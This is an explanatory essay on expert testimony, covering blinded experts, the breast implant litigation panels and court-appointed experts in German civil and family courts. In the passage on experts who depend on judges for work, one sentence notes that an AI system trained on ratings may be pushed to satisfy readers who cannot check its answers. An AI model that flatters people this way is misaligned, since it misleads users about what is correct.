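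1. One side decides, without telling the court or its opponent, to go through a neutral intermediary. Its lawyer pays the expert's fee, specifies the qualifications needed and supplies a file of the facts.
2. The intermediary finds a qualified expert who is willing to testify for either side. It could pick at random from a list of experts it has already screened.
3. The expert reads the file without knowing who sent it, asks for anything that is missing, and writes a report.
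4. The intermediary passes the report to the lawyer, who may use it or drop it. A lawyer who drops it can settle the case or hire an ordinary expert, and the other side will generally never find out.
5. If the lawyer uses the report, the expert learns who the client is, prepares to testify and explains the procedure to the jury.

Choosing the expert at random stops lawyers from picking one who already favours their side, and hiding the client's identity stops the expert from slanting the opinion to suit the client. A blinded expert requires no action from the judge, unlike a court-appointed expert or the panels of neutral scientists that judges chose in the breast implant litigation. Robertson expects lawyers to use blinded experts out of self-interest, since a favourable opinion should impress a jury and they can keep an unfavourable one secret.

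Bias can still enter when an expert is blinded to who the client is. The side that assembles the file can emphasise helpful documents or leave out awkward ones. The expert may not notice what is missing, and may guess the client from what is there. Bias can also enter after the expert learns who the client is. The written report fixes the main opinion, but the Static-99R survey suggests that an expert can still choose how alarming to make it sound.

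### What jurors make of blinded experts

Robertson and Yokum tested whether jurors would find blinded experts more persuasive. They showed 275 mock jurors from across the United States an online video of a staged medical malpractice trial, with one medical expert for each side. They randomly assigned each juror to a version in which the plaintiff's expert, the defendant's expert or neither was blinded. Some jurors also heard the judge explain what blinding meant.

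With two ordinary experts, 46% of jurors found the doctor negligent. A blinded expert roughly doubled the odds of a verdict for the side that presented one. Starting from 46%, about 63% of jurors would find negligence if the plaintiff's expert was blinded, and about 30% if the defendant's was. A blinded expert also raised or lowered average damages by more than $100,000. Lawyers could benefit from using a blinded expert even if the judge gave no special instruction.

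Robertson and Yokum wrote the case so that the doctor was negligent. When the defence had the blinded expert, jurors moved further from the right answer. The experiment shows that jurors trust blinded experts more, which improves verdicts only if blinded experts are usually right.

The advantage may also depend on the type of case. In *Mock Juror and Jury Assessment of Blinded Expert Witnesses* (2016), juries in a civil case considered blinded experts more credible during deliberation, although other facts and the jurors' cultural values also mattered. In a criminal case, a blinded expert helped the defence but not the prosecution. Perhaps jurors who need proof beyond reasonable doubt are easier to persuade to acquit than to convict.

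### Whether blinding makes experts more accurate

Wong, Aharoni and colleagues (2015), in *The Potential of Blind Collaborative Justice*, tested the accuracy of experts. They recruited 580 people through scientific societies, more than half of whom had served as expert witnesses, and gave them a made-up theft case with a correct answer. Face recognition software had identified the defendant as someone who used a particular stairwell. About 10% of the people in the building had used that stairwell. The software flagged 99% of them, but also wrongly flagged 11% of everyone else. The researchers asked how likely it was that the defendant had used the stairwell.

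If 1,000 people were in the building and 100 of them used the stairwell, the software would flag 99 of those 100 and 99 of the other 900. A flagged person would therefore have a 50% chance of having used the stairwell.

Participants learned that the prosecution or the defence had hired them, or did not learn which side had. About half also learned in advance that 12 scientists with doctorates had all agreed on 50%. The table shows how far the average answer was from 50%, in percentage points, after adjusting for participants' sex.

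| Information about the panel's answer | Defence | Side hidden | Prosecution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not told | 32.6 | 33.6 | 34.8 |
| Told in advance | 28.3 | 28.9 | 33.3 |

Blinding gave no clear advantage. Without the panel's answer, 88% of participants were wrong, and the most common answer was 10%. Hiding the client from an expert cannot help if the expert does not know how to do the calculation. The panel's answer helped a little, but participants who saw it were still off by about 30 points on average.

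This is weaker evidence against blinding than it seems. The participants filled in an online questionnaire and never met a lawyer, so they may have felt little loyalty to either side. The measure could also hide bias because it ignores the direction of errors. If working for the prosecution pushed one person's answer from 10% to 20% and another's from 80% to 90%, their average error would not change. Murrie and colleagues showed that hiring can bias experts, but nobody in their experiment was blinded. Neither study shows how much blinding would improve the opinions of experts who know their subject and have a real client.

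### Buying several blind opinions

A party that can drop an unfavourable opinion might keep asking experts until it gets a favourable one. The law professor Jonah Gelbach calls this expert mining. Suppose each blinded expert has a 5% chance of wrongly supporting the side that asked. A side that secretly consulted ten of them would have about a 40% chance of getting at least one favourable opinion, which it could then present as unbiased.

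Robertson would require a side that uses a blinded opinion at trial to disclose every other blinded opinion it obtained on the same question, so the jury would also hear about the nine experts who disagreed. The Civil Jury Project describes a stricter rule, in which a side cannot request a second blinded expert and the intermediary swears that it consulted only one.

Gelbach agrees that disclosure would stop expert mining from misleading jurors, but thinks some lawyers would still try it. If jurors considered unfavourable opinions of a certain kind unreliable, a lawyer might buy a second opinion and expect the jury to discount the first. Robertson replies that jurors seldom have the error rates they would need to discount an opinion this way, for instance when a doctor says whether a colleague's care was good enough. The next blinded expert will probably agree with the first, so a lawyer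 would usually do better to hide the unfavourable opinion and hire an ordinary expert. Each new expert also charges hundreds of dollars an hour to learn the case, which deters lawyers but would hardly discourage someone from asking an AI explainer the same question again.

Suppose both sides follow the rule, each consults one blinded expert, and the experts make independent mistakes 5% of the time. In about 90% of cases, only the side that is right would have a favourable blinded opinion. In 0.25%, only the side that is wrong would have one, and in the rest, both sides or neither would. But experts with the same training may make the same mistakes, as Goldman's argument about counting heads implies. If most of a field is wrong, an expert chosen from it at random will usually be wrong too.

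Jurors who see only ordinary experts would not know whether a blinded expert had already rejected one side's case. If blinding became routine, they might treat its absence as a bad sign, as the shrewd judge in Milgrom and Roberts's model learns from a company's silence. The disclosure rule would also need to cover every intermediary and every related lawsuit. Otherwise, a company facing thousands of similar claims could obtain one blinded opinion for each and use only the favorable ones.

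## The breast implant litigation: panels of neutral scientists

A blinded expert still works for one side, which can keep an unfavourable opinion secret. An expert appointed by a judge reports to the court, so both sides see the opinion. In 1996 two American judges appointed panels of scientists to help settle whether silicone breast implants cause disease. Hooper, Cecil and Willging compared the two panels for the Federal Judicial Center in *Neutral Science Panels* (2001).

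### What the two sides disagreed about

Silicone gel implants went on sale in the United States in the early 1960s, before the law required safety tests for such devices. By the 1990s, between one and two million women had them, according to Jasanoff's *Expert Games in Silicone Gel Breast Implant Litigation*. The implants clearly could rupture, leak, and cause painful scarring around the breast. The dispute was about whether the escaped silicone also turned the immune system against the body, causing connective tissue diseases such as lupus and rheumatoid arthritis.

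In December 1991 a jury awarded $7.34 million to a California woman who blamed her implants for such a disease. The next month, the head of the Food and Drug Administration asked for a voluntary halt to their use. More than 440,000 women eventually made claims. A $4.25 billion settlement collapsed, and Dow Corning, the largest manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1995.

The research lagged behind the lawsuits. In June 1994 the Mayo Clinic published a study of 749 women with implants and about twice as many without them, which found no significant increase in connective tissue disease. Several later studies had similar results. Lawyers for the women then argued that researchers had looked for the wrong illness, and that silicone caused an "atypical" disease with symptoms such as fatigue, headaches and joint pain. Judge Robert Jones noted in *Hall v. Baxter Healthcare Corp* (1996) that the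 list included hundreds of symptoms common in the general population.

A study that looks for lupus could miss a new illness with vaguer symptoms. But Marcia Angell, the executive editor of the New England Journal of Medicine, replied that nobody can test whether implants cause an illness that hasn't been clearly described. In court this uncertainty favours the manufacturers, because the plaintiffs have to prove their case. Michael Williams, the plaintiffs' chief trial lawyer in Oregon, thought this was unfair. He argued that the companies had sold implants without clinical trials and had vouched for their safety with the same kinds of indirect evidence they now wanted to exclude.

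### Why the judges wanted their own scientists

Jones had about 70 of these cases in Oregon. Lawyers for both sides gave him a day-long tutorial on the science, which convinced him that he needed help. The manufacturers then filed 25 motions to exclude the plaintiffs' experts, so he had to apply the Daubert standard to epidemiology, rheumatology, immunology and chemistry.

Judge Sam Pointer in Alabama was preparing about 27,000 federal cases for trial in courts around the country. When a manufacturer suggested a national panel of experts in 1994, he declined because he expected it to be expensive and its findings to become outdated quickly. In 1996 the plaintiffs' lawyers asked for one, because Jones and two judges in New York had begun looking for their own experts and the lawyers preferred a single panel under a judge they trusted. One lawyer called it "our last chance to keep the right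 to jury trials alive". The manufacturers now objected, arguing that a judge who handled only the pretrial work could not appoint experts for the trials. Both sides seem to have cared more about who would run the panel than about whether courts should use neutral experts.

Pointer appointed his panel under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which lets a judge appoint an expert witness. The judge must explain the expert's duties in writing or at a conference. Each side may question the expert before trial, cross-examine the expert at trial, and still call its own experts. Jones wanted advice for himself and did not need more witnesses for the jury, so he relied on a court's inherent power to appoint technical advisers, whom the parties have no automatic right to question.

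| | Oregon panel | National panel |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Help Jones decide whether jurors could hear the plaintiffs' experts | Provide testimony for trials across the country |
| Main product | Four separate reports | Videotaped testimony, based on a joint report |
| Number of cases | About 70 | About 27,000 |
| Time taken | About 4 months | 3 years |
| Cost of the panel | About $76,000 | About $940,000 |
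| Cost of lawyers for the scientists | None | About $1.16 million |
| Who paid | The parties | The federal courts paid about $734,000 and the parties paid the rest |

The national panel cost about $80 per case, compared with about $1,100 in Oregon. But it could only be good value if courts across the country used its work.

### Finding scientists without a stake in the dispute

Judge Jones asked his cousin Richard Jones, a retired biochemistry professor, to find the advisers. Dr Jones started with about 75 names. Most of Oregon's rheumatologists had ruled themselves out by endorsing a newspaper article saying that implants did not cause connective tissue disease, so he recruited one from Seattle. No local toxicologist was able or willing to serve, and the judge eventually appointed a chemist instead. The first choice of epidemiologist withdrew because of a conflict of interest, and Merwyn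 Greenlick, who had been helping to screen the candidates, took the job. Lawyers on both sides complained that they had little say in the selection.

Pointer's search was more elaborate. His selection panel of six scientists, doctors and legal scholars, including Dr Jones, telephoned hundreds of scientists over six months and spent about half its time looking for conflicts of interest. Candidates had to sign a form about their investments, research funding, public statements and personal ties to anyone with a stake in the litigation. The form worked better than conversation. One candidate said on the telephone that there was no conflict, but then refused to sign and admitted testifying for a manufacturer six months earlier for a five-figure fee. All four scientists who eventually joined the neutral panel had turned the job down at least once.

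The selection panel would not consider anyone who had studied the effects of breast implants, so the four scientists had to learn the research as they went along. Indirect ties to industry were also hard to avoid. When a lawyer asked one panel member whether any colleagues had grants from drug or device companies, the scientist joked that many of the 200 people in the faculty would lose their jobs without such grants.

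### What the judges asked

Jones asked his advisers whether the plaintiffs' experts had used accepted methods and reliable data, whether the methods and data supported the experts' conclusions, and whether the data applied to the illness in question. He also asked what other evidence could justify a conclusion if the epidemiology was missing or inconclusive. Daubert seemed to require the advisers to assess methods separately from conclusions, which some found difficult because scientists do not draw a clear line between the two.

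To help the advisers answer, Jones held a four-day hearing in August 1996. Experts for the two sides testified one field at a time, and the judge, his advisers and the lawyers all questioned them. Jones did not allow questions about bias or who had funded the research.

Pointer asked his panel whether existing research gave a reliable and reasonable basis for concluding that implants cause or worsen classic connective tissue disease, atypical disease or immune problems. He also asked whether other qualified scientists could legitimately disagree with the panel's answers. The second question is especially useful to lay decision-makers, because hearing one expert from each side can make a field look evenly split when most of its experts agree.

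One of the plaintiffs' lawyers objected that Pointer had told the scientists to use their own fields' standards of proof. Those standards are usually stricter than the civil courts' standard of "more likely than not". If a panel thought there was a 60% chance that implants caused a disease, it might report that nobody had established a link, even though a juror who agreed with that estimate should find for the plaintiff. The difference probably mattered little here, because the panel's epidemiologist found no association, but it could decide a closer case.

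The two sides sent the national panel more than 35 feet of documents, and Pointer had to press them to list the 40 articles they most wanted each scientist to read.

### What the scientists found

The national panel reported in November 1998. Its epidemiologist found no association between implants and any of the connective tissue diseases, separately or together. The toxicologist concluded that most of the animal research showed no effect on the frequency or severity of autoimmune disease. The immunologist criticised many of the studies for poor comparison groups and did not find that silicone caused a general abnormality in the immune system. The rheumatologist found nothing distinctive about the women's complaints and pointed out that many of them are common in people without implants.

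The Oregon advisers had submitted their reports two years earlier. The immunologist, Mary Stenzel-Poore, said it took "a substantial leap of faith" to infer disease in women from effects in rodents. The rheumatologist thought a silicone-related illness might be a reasonable hypothesis that still needed proper testing.

Greenlick was more sympathetic to the plaintiffs' experts. He took seriously a study led by Charles Hennekens that surveyed about 400,000 women in health care, including more than 10,000 with implants. Women with implants had 1.24 times the risk of connective tissue disease as women without them. By the formula the Ninth Circuit used in the Bendectin case, this gives only a 19% chance that implants caused any one woman's illness. Jones held that the plaintiffs had to show a relative risk above 2.0.

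In his report to the judge, Greenlick wrote that it was not scientifically appropriate to disregard smaller risks, because an average can hide large differences between people. Suppose implants multiply the risk by 3.4 for 10% of women and have no effect on the rest. If all the women start with the same risk, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 3.4 + 0.9 × 1, or 1.24, which matches the study. But if a susceptible woman with implants becomes ill, the chance that the implants caused her illness is 2.4/3.4, or about 71%. Greenlick added that a small increase in classic disease might point to a larger increase in atypical disease, if the two had a plausible biological link. He concluded that the epidemiologists on both sides had used reasoning generally accepted in their field.

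Jones nevertheless excluded the plaintiffs' epidemiologist, David Goldsmith, for good reasons. The plaintiffs' experts had not tried to show that these women differed from the average woman in the studies. When Greenlick asked Goldsmith at the hearing how certain he was that implants caused atypical disease, Goldsmith also put the chance below 50%. He was later willing to say that a link was more likely than not, citing a new summary of unpublished research, but that research included only three women with breast implants.

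Greenlick's question therefore helped the manufacturers to exclude an expert whose reasoning he accepted. The exchange also suggests that neutral scientists can be useful as questioners. A defence lawyer in the national litigation thought that the parties' experts admitted things in front of the panel that they would not normally have told opposing lawyers.

The chemist, Ronald McClard, also took a milder view than Jones did in his ruling. He had strong reservations about some of the plaintiffs' evidence, but thought the chemists had used appropriate methods. He compared their disagreement to two doctors arguing over a shadow on a chest X-ray. Jones had already excluded the experts who would have connected silicone's behavior in the body to disease. He then excluded the plaintiffs' chemists on the ground that, without those experts, evidence of that behavior could not prove that silicone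 causes disease.

Jones also excluded Shanna Swan, the California official who had been one of the Bendectin families' experts. She wanted to testify that the existing studies of implants were invalid, but he called her opinions "educated guesses dressed up in evening clothes".

Jones's advisers agreed less than he thought. According to Hooper and colleagues, he believed that their reports had all reached essentially the same conclusion. But Greenlick gave weight to the Hennekens study, while the rheumatologist distrusted it because the women had reported their own diagnoses and no doctor had examined them for the study. If Jones had appointed only one of them, he would have had no sign that neutral scientists disagreed about it. A member of the national panel wished that Pointer had appointed two people from each field, so that every finding would rest on agreement between them, but this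 might have doubled the cost.

### Questioning the scientists

Jones had assured Stenzel-Poore that he did not plan a hearing at which lawyers would question the advisers. After the plaintiffs objected, he held one three days after the reports arrived, but limited it to the scientific basis for the advisers' views. Nearly all the plaintiffs' lawyers and several of the manufacturers' lawyers thought the limited hearing was inadequate. One adviser agreed, saying the lawyers should have been able to take full depositions, in which a witness answers questions under oath before trial.

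The national panel faced much more scrutiny. In February 1999 each side had up to three hours to question each scientist, and had to send most of its questions in advance. In April the scientists testified on video for eight consecutive days. The plaintiffs' lawyers asked for their notes, drafts and messages to each other. Pointer ruled that the panel had no general right to keep these secret, though he restricted what the scientists had to hand over. One scientist had overwritten each draft in case a lawyer asked for it.

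Several of the scientists found the process intrusive, and one thought the report should be judged solely on its scientific merit. Pointer had appointed lawyers to represent the scientists, and the lawyers' fees and expenses exceeded the total cost of the panel.

The questioning uncovered financial ties that the screening had missed. One panel member had raised money from manufacturers for a conference unrelated to implants, and had disclosed a $5,000 contribution from one company but not a $500 contribution from another. The second company had also paid the scientist $750 to attend a half-day meeting, and one of its foreign subsidiaries was funding work by a statistician who had helped with the scientist's part of the report. The plaintiffs asked Pointer to remove the whole panel and withdraw its report.

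Pointer refused. He found that these contacts had not affected the scientist's work, and said he had deliberately left panel members free to deal with the companies on other subjects. He reasoned that excluding everyone with industry ties would rule out many of the academics best qualified to serve. But he let the plaintiffs' lawyers cross-examine the scientist on video about the payments. The scientist threatened to resign, then answered all their questions.

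The payments were small, and the procedure was partly to blame. The conflict form required panel members to notify the selection panel of any changes, but that panel no longer existed, and nobody had screened the statistician. Pointer may well have been right that the report was unbiased. Even so, it was a hostile lawyer who found these conflicts of interest, after the selection panel had spent months looking for any.

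### Can a judge's choice of experts be neutral?

Sheila Jasanoff, who studies how courts and governments use science, argues that screening experts for financial interests does not make them neutral. She thinks both judges paid less attention to people's existing beliefs, including their own, than to financial interests. Jones's wife had received implants after cancer surgery and was satisfied with them. He disclosed this to the lawyers but kept the case.

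Jasanoff also argues that judges influence the answer by choosing which sciences to consult and what to ask. Pointer's panel had no chemist, although the plaintiffs' case relied partly on similarities between silicone and silica, a mineral linked to autoimmune disease in workers exposed to it. Jones dismissed atypical disease as an untested hypothesis, while Pointer told his panel to consider it. Jasanoff asks whether the two panels were judging the same case. She adds that Jones overlooked Greenlick's more nuanced view.

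Jasanoff wrote before the national panel had reported, and its findings partly answer her argument. If the judges' choices had largely determined the results, the two panels could easily have reached different conclusions. Instead, both found little scientific support for the claim that implants cause disease throughout the body, and later independent reviews agreed. The lack of a chemist does not seem to have mattered much either. The panel's lawyers eventually hired one, but the chemist's report arrived too late to influence the findings. One panel member thought the chemistry was no longer relevant, because the panel had found no immune disturbance for it to explain.

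The agreement between the panels is weaker evidence than it looks, because they were not independent in Goldman's sense. Dr Jones helped choose both, and they relied on much of the same research. The later reviews make it unlikely that the panels were wrong about the main question. But Jasanoff's criticism still applies to the Oregon ruling, because a judge had to draw a conclusion from four differing reports, and he passed over some of what the epidemiologist had told him.

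### Why judges seldom appoint experts

Hooper and colleagues thought that both panels had produced exceptionally good reports, but they advised judges to appoint such panels only in extraordinary cases. Good candidates were hard to find and reluctant to serve. Some of the people Pointer's selection panel approached did not want to get involved with the legal system, and a few saw little prestige in doing so. The panels also took a lot of time and money to run, and the scientists did not know what the courts expected of them.

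Judges were already wary of appointing experts. In a 1993 survey by Cecil and Willging, only about a fifth of federal trial judges said they had ever appointed one. Those who had usually found the experts personally, often through existing relationships, and seldom chose people the parties had nominated. American judges are used to letting the two sides supply the evidence, and one appeals court has said appointments of technical advisers should be "hen's teeth rare".

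The breast implant panels also came too late to help many jurors. The Oregon cases that depended on Jones's ruling settled, so no appeals court reviewed it. In March 2001, technicians were still editing the national panel's videotapes, and most of the cases had already settled. The panel's report mainly influenced judges and negotiators. Judges cited it when they excluded experts who linked implants to disease throughout the body, and manufacturers paid less to settle such claims. In one trial, the judge kept the panel's findings from the jurors, who awarded the plaintiff $10 million. The judge later overturned the verdict for lack of reliable scientific evidence.

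Lawyers' opinions of the panels mostly depended on whether the findings had helped their clients. The manufacturers' lawyers valued the national report, and one said it gave judges without scientific training the courage to rule. Most of the plaintiffs' lawyers saw little use in it and thought new studies would soon outdate it.

Some of the problems look fixable. Most members of the national panel thought they could have finished in a year with firmer deadlines. Hooper and colleagues recommended written rules on conflicts of interest that also cover assistants, a clear statement of the experts' duties before they accept the job, and someone to coordinate their work. They also pointed out that many cases need only one neutral expert. One panel member suggested keeping lists of already screened experts so that judges would not have to start a new search for every case.

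## Germany: experts chosen by the court

German judges already choose experts from lists of this kind, and they routinely appoint one when a lawsuit depends on medicine or engineering. American judges rarely do so, even in disputes as large as the one over breast implants. Germany therefore shows more clearly how a neutral expert works in ordinary cases and what can go wrong.

### An ordinary case

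Timmerbeil (2003), in *The Role of Expert Witnesses in German and U.S. Civil Litigation*, imagines the same lawsuit in both countries' courts. A patient called Paul has his appendix removed and then develops headaches and pains in his arms and legs. A second operation cures him but costs $20,000, so he sues the hospital. The only question is whether the first operation caused his symptoms. Most medical experts would use Method 1, which leads to the answer yes, but some prefer Method 2, which leads to the answer no.

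Under Germany's Code of Civil Procedure, the judge selects the expert. The judge may ask the parties for names and must appoint anyone they both accept. Bohlander, a German judge writing in 1998, says in *The German Advantage Revisited* that the parties very often cannot agree. The judge then usually consults a list, giving priority to people with an official designation in the field. Paul's judge picks Emma, who is well known for her articles supporting Method 2.

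Paul can ask the court to remove Emma for bias only on grounds that would disqualify a judge, such as her being a friend or relative of the other side. Her preference for Method 2 isn't one of those grounds.

Next, the judge tells Emma what to investigate. If the parties dispute the facts, the judge decides which facts Emma should assume. The judge also decides whether she may contact the parties. The court must show the parties its instructions, and if the judge briefs Emma at a hearing, the parties may attend. Wolf's *Legal Evidence in Germany* gives the text of these rules.

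Emma examines Paul and writes a report using Method 2. The law does not require her to mention other methods, and she leaves out Method 1 because she thinks the judge expects her to choose one method. The parties can object to the report, send further questions and ask for her to explain it in court. Bohlander says that experts appear in person only in exceptional cases.

At the hearing, the judge asks Emma whether other experts support Method 2, and she says that several do. When Paul's lawyer asks about Method 1, Emma replies that many experts use it, but that Method 2 is the modern approach and no longer a minority view. The lawyer asks nothing more, because German procedure does not allow leading questions and attacking Emma would also mean attacking the judge who chose her. The judge rules for the hospital, and Paul has to pay for Emma's work. He could appeal, but he would risk having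 to pay for a second round.

An American jury would probably have heard one expert for each method and might have thought the profession was evenly divided. Paul's judge heard only one expert and never learned that most of the profession disagreed with that expert. Judge Pointer asked his breast implant panel whether other qualified scientists could legitimately disagree. Paul's judge asked something similar, but only the expert whose method was in question could answer.

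The result also depends on which expert the judge chooses. Suppose 70% of specialists use Method 1. If the judge picks one at random and accepts the opinion, Paul has a 70% chance of winning, whichever method is correct. If the judge picked two at random, their opinions would conflict 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). The judge would then know that specialists disagree, though not which method is better.

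### What a private report can do

Timmerbeil's Paul could also hire his own expert. German courts treat such an expert's report as part of the party's argument, not as evidence. The expert doesn't testify, and the judge cannot base a decision on the report alone. If each side files such a report and they conflict, the judge has to appoint a court expert.

Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, has nevertheless made private expert reports more useful by requiring judges to address them and explain any decision not to follow them. The losing side must also reimburse the reasonable cost of the winner's expert.

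Suppose Paul's expert writes that most specialists use Method 1, cites the main textbooks, and points out that Emma's report never mentions the method. The judge still can't tell which method is right, but can easily check whether Emma discussed Method 1 and whether the textbooks recommend it. The judge could then ask Emma to explain the omission or appoint a second expert. If the second expert confirmed that specialists have good reasons to prefer Method 1, Paul could win.

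Even in this best case, Timmerbeil expects that Paul would most likely lose, because judges rarely appoint another expert after reading a private report. Paul also has to pay his expert up front and gets the money back only if he wins. But his expert only has to show the judge a gap that needs an explanation, which is easier than persuading jurors to prefer one opinion to another, as an expert hired by a party in an American case has to do.

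### Langbein's case for the German system

The American legal scholar John Langbein made the best-known case for German procedure in a 1985 article, *The German Advantage in Civil Procedure*. He argued that American lawyers have too much control over gathering the facts. Each side investigates separately, rehearses its witnesses and prepares for everything that might come up at trial. In Germany the judge leads the inquiry, questions the witnesses and stops when there is enough evidence to decide.

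Langbein thought partisan control particularly damaged expert evidence. American trial lawyers, he wrote, call their experts saxophones, because the lawyer plays the tune. Money is only part of the problem, since "nobody likes to disappoint a patron". In Germany the patron is the court, and Langbein described experts there as judges' aides, who can get more work by building a reputation with judges.

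Langbein did not think giving up cross-examination would do much harm. An old boast calls it the greatest engine ever invented for finding the truth, but Langbein called this "nothing more than an article of faith" (quoted in Bryant, *Justice and Advantage in Civil Procedure*).

The German approach saves effort. Timmerbeil cites a survey of 529 civil trials in California in 1985 and 1986. Experts testified in 86% of them, with an average of 3.3 experts per trial. A German court normally appoints one. It also has to give written reasons for following or rejecting the expert's opinion, which an American jury does not have to do.

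In Bohlander's experience, a judge who hears many building disputes becomes familiar with recurring problems and learns which experts explain them well, which jurors have no chance to do. However, a judge who has read 50 reports by one engineer doesn't necessarily know how many were right, because a judgment seldom leads to a later test of the engineer's opinion. The judge learns more about how clear and thorough the engineer is than about the engineer's track record, which Goldman wanted novices to use.

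### The replies

Gross (1987), in *The American Advantage*, accepted that German courts were cheaper and faster but was not convinced that they were more accurate. The length of a case is easy to measure, but there is rarely outside evidence of whether the judgment was correct. Germany and the United States also send different disputes to court and settle different ones. A fair comparison would have to include the settlements, for which nobody had data.

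Gross thought German judgments were probably more consistent. If similar cases end differently, some of the judgments must be wrong, so high accuracy requires consistency. But consistency isn't enough, since a court can make the same mistake every time. Gross was writing about procedure in general, but the point also applies to experts. If the judges in Paul's city always appointed Emma, patients like him would get consistent judgments, all based on Method 2.

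Gross worried most about what happens when a centralised system goes wrong. German procedure depends on well-trained, honest judges, and he thought bad ones would do more harm there than in a system where lawyers and jurors share the work. Langbein himself admitted that he might prefer American procedure to trusting some of the judges in his home county in Illinois. Gross said he was only partly convinced by his own arguments. They are a reason to be cautious about copying Germany, but they don't show that German courts decide badly.

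Ronald Allen and three co-authors attacked Langbein's description of Germany more directly in 1988. They said he had too little data for his conclusions, and that a judge who runs the inquiry may prejudge the case. They cited Caesar-Wolf's study of how German judges dictate summaries of testimony. A judge could distort what a witness said, or lead the witness towards a statement that matched the judge's own view. An expert's written report is harder to distort in this way, but the judge still sets the question and chooses the facts behind it.

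Allen and his co-authors warned that experts could become "secret judges". They also thought that courts were reluctant to appoint experts because doing so undermined the judge's authority. In their view, judges often used stock phrases to explain why they accepted or rejected an expert's report. If so, the duty to give reasons is a weaker safeguard than it sounds.

Bohlander disagreed that experts were secret judges. He wrote that German judges appoint experts quite often, and that he never felt he was giving away his power to decide. If a report was unconvincing or unintelligible, a judge would ask the expert to redo it or perhaps appoint another. He asked what the alternative was, since judges could hardly all study medicine and structural engineering. That is a good reason for using experts, but a judge's feeling of being in control is weak evidence about who is deciding. A judge would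 still find a report convincing if it was confident and well written but contained a serious mistake.

### How often judges follow the expert

Timmerbeil reports that German courts follow the appointed expert in 95% of cases, a figure taken from a 1986 article by Horst Sendler that referred to empirical studies. Timmerbeil does not say which courts those studies covered, how many cases they included or what counted as following the expert, so the number is only a rough indication. American courts seem to behave similarly when they appoint an expert. In a Federal Judicial Center study that Timmerbeil cites, the decision matched the expert's view in 56 of 58 cases.

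Even an exact figure for how often judges follow the expert would not show whether they defer too much. Suppose two courts each decide 1,000 cases, each with one yes-or-no question for the expert, and both follow the expert 95% of the time. In the first court, 950 reports are correct, and the judges spot and reject the other 50, so they decide every case correctly. In the second, only 700 reports are correct, and the judges reject 50 at random, so they decide only about 680 cases correctly.

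| | First court | Second court |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reports | 950 | 700 |
| Reports the judges follow | 950 | 950 |
| Correct decisions | 1,000 | 680 |

Researchers could tell the two courts apart by looking at which reports the judges reject. If the judges rejected mostly bad reports, that would show sensitivity to quality, in the sense used for mock jurors. The overall rate of agreement does not measure this.

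A simple count of how often courts follow their experts could also miss some careful work by judges. If a judge distrusts the first report, appoints a second expert and accepts the second opinion, the count may show only that the court followed its expert. But Timmerbeil thinks courts usually go along with experts because they often lack the knowledge to check the reasoning, which sounds more like deference than careful review.

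### The quality of family-court reports

The best evidence about the reports themselves comes from family courts. When separated parents fight over custody, a judge may ask a psychologist to assess the family and recommend what to do. American judges also often prefer to appoint their own expert in these cases, since a parent may refuse to cooperate with the other parent's expert. In a 2018 survey by Ekert and Heiderhoff, about 600 German family judges reported ordering a report in an average of 20% of child cases in local courts and 29% in appeal courts.

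Salewski and Stürmer (2014), two psychologists at the University of Hagen, assessed the quality of psychological reports for family courts in *Qualitätsmerkmale in der familienrechtspsychologischen Begutachtung*. Germans usually call their research the Hagen study. According to Banse (2017), in *Qualitätssicherung von rechtspsychologischen Sachverständigengutachten durch ein moderiertes Peer-Reviewverfahren*, they set out to cover every such report in four local court districts in the area of the Hamm appeal court. They compared the 116 reports in their sample with minimum scientific standards.

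Only a minority of the reports met the standards. In 85.5%, the psychologist did not explain the choice of assessment methods. In 35%, all the information came from problematic methods, such as unstructured conversations, observations that a reader could not retrace and questionable tests. These figures appear in *Tatort Familiengericht*, a book that attacks the family courts and says that at least half of reports are wrong.

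The Hagen figures don't support that conclusion. A psychologist can use poor methods and still recommend the right home for a child, perhaps because the answer is obvious. Nobody knows the correct recommendation in most custody cases, so Salewski and Stürmer could assess only the psychologists' methods. Four districts in one part of Germany may not represent the rest of the country. Custody reports may also be worse than reports on cracked walls, where an engineer has something to measure.

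Still, the results make it harder to explain the 95% figure by the quality of the reports alone. If judges in these courts also followed 95% of reports, they rejected at most 5%, so they followed at least 30% of all the reports even though these relied entirely on problematic methods. Judges might have had other evidence pointing the same way, and the 95% figure is decades older and may not apply to family courts. Researchers should next check whether judges reject weak reports more often than sound ones.

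Even a judge without a psychology degree can notice one of these faults, that a report gives no reason for choosing a particular test, and can ask for the reason. Judges as a group did recognise a problem. Joachim Lüblinghoff of the German Judges' Association told OPK, the chamber of psychotherapists in eastern Germany, that the association had long been aware of considerable deficits with serious effects on families.

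Some family judges had little experience. *Qualitätssicherung in Kindschaftsverfahren*, a paper from the German parliament (Bundestag), noted that one year of professional experience was enough to become a family judge. Before German reunification, the requirement had been three years.

Most of the proposed remedies help judges check reports or have other psychologists check them. Legal, psychological and medical associations worked together on *Mindestanforderungen an die Qualität von Sachverständigengutachten im Kindschaftsrecht* (Arbeitsgruppe Familienrechtliche Gutachten), which sets minimum standards for reports in child cases. With these standards, a judge can at least spot missing steps. Banse proposed moderated peer review, and the government later published *Abschlussbericht zum Pilotprojekt „Professionelle Selbstkontrolle“* (2020), the final report of a pilot project on online peer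 review. Peer reviewers can find mistakes that a judge would miss, though they may share the habits of the psychologists they review.

### Experts who depend on judges for work

German experts have no hiring party to please, but many depend on judges for further appointments. Langbein wrote that the most important factor in a judge's choice of expert is good experience with that expert in an earlier case. According to Bohlander, experts often earn a substantial part of their living from court work, which gives them "every incentive to perform impeccably".

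That is true if judges can recognise an impeccable report. A judge can easily see whether a report is punctual, clear and decisive, but not whether it is correct. Emma writes carefully because she wants to stay on the judge's list, but her wish to please the judge is also part of why she leaves out Method 1, which might confuse him or her. Leaving it out misleads the court. An AI system trained on people's ratings of its answers can have a similar incentive to satisfy readers who can't check them.

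Experts might also adapt to what they think the judge already believes. Unlike the allegiance effect in American courts, this bias wouldn't consistently favour one side, because a judge usually has no stake in who wins. But if a judge leans towards the hospital and the expert picks up on this, the report will seem to confirm the judge's first impression when that impression partly shaped it. The rule that parties must see the judge's instructions reduces the risk, although a judge could still reveal a leaning by telephone.

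There is little good evidence on how often this happens. In a dissertation at the University of Munich, Jordan asked experts how much the work mattered to them financially and what feedback the people who commissioned it gave them. Such a survey can show that experts have a reason to please a court, but not how much it changes their opinions. Experts are also poor judges of their own bias, as Murrie and colleagues' experiment showed. A stronger test would repeat that experiment with a judge in place of the lawyer. Researchers would give experts the same file, vary only the judge's apparent leaning, and compare the reports.

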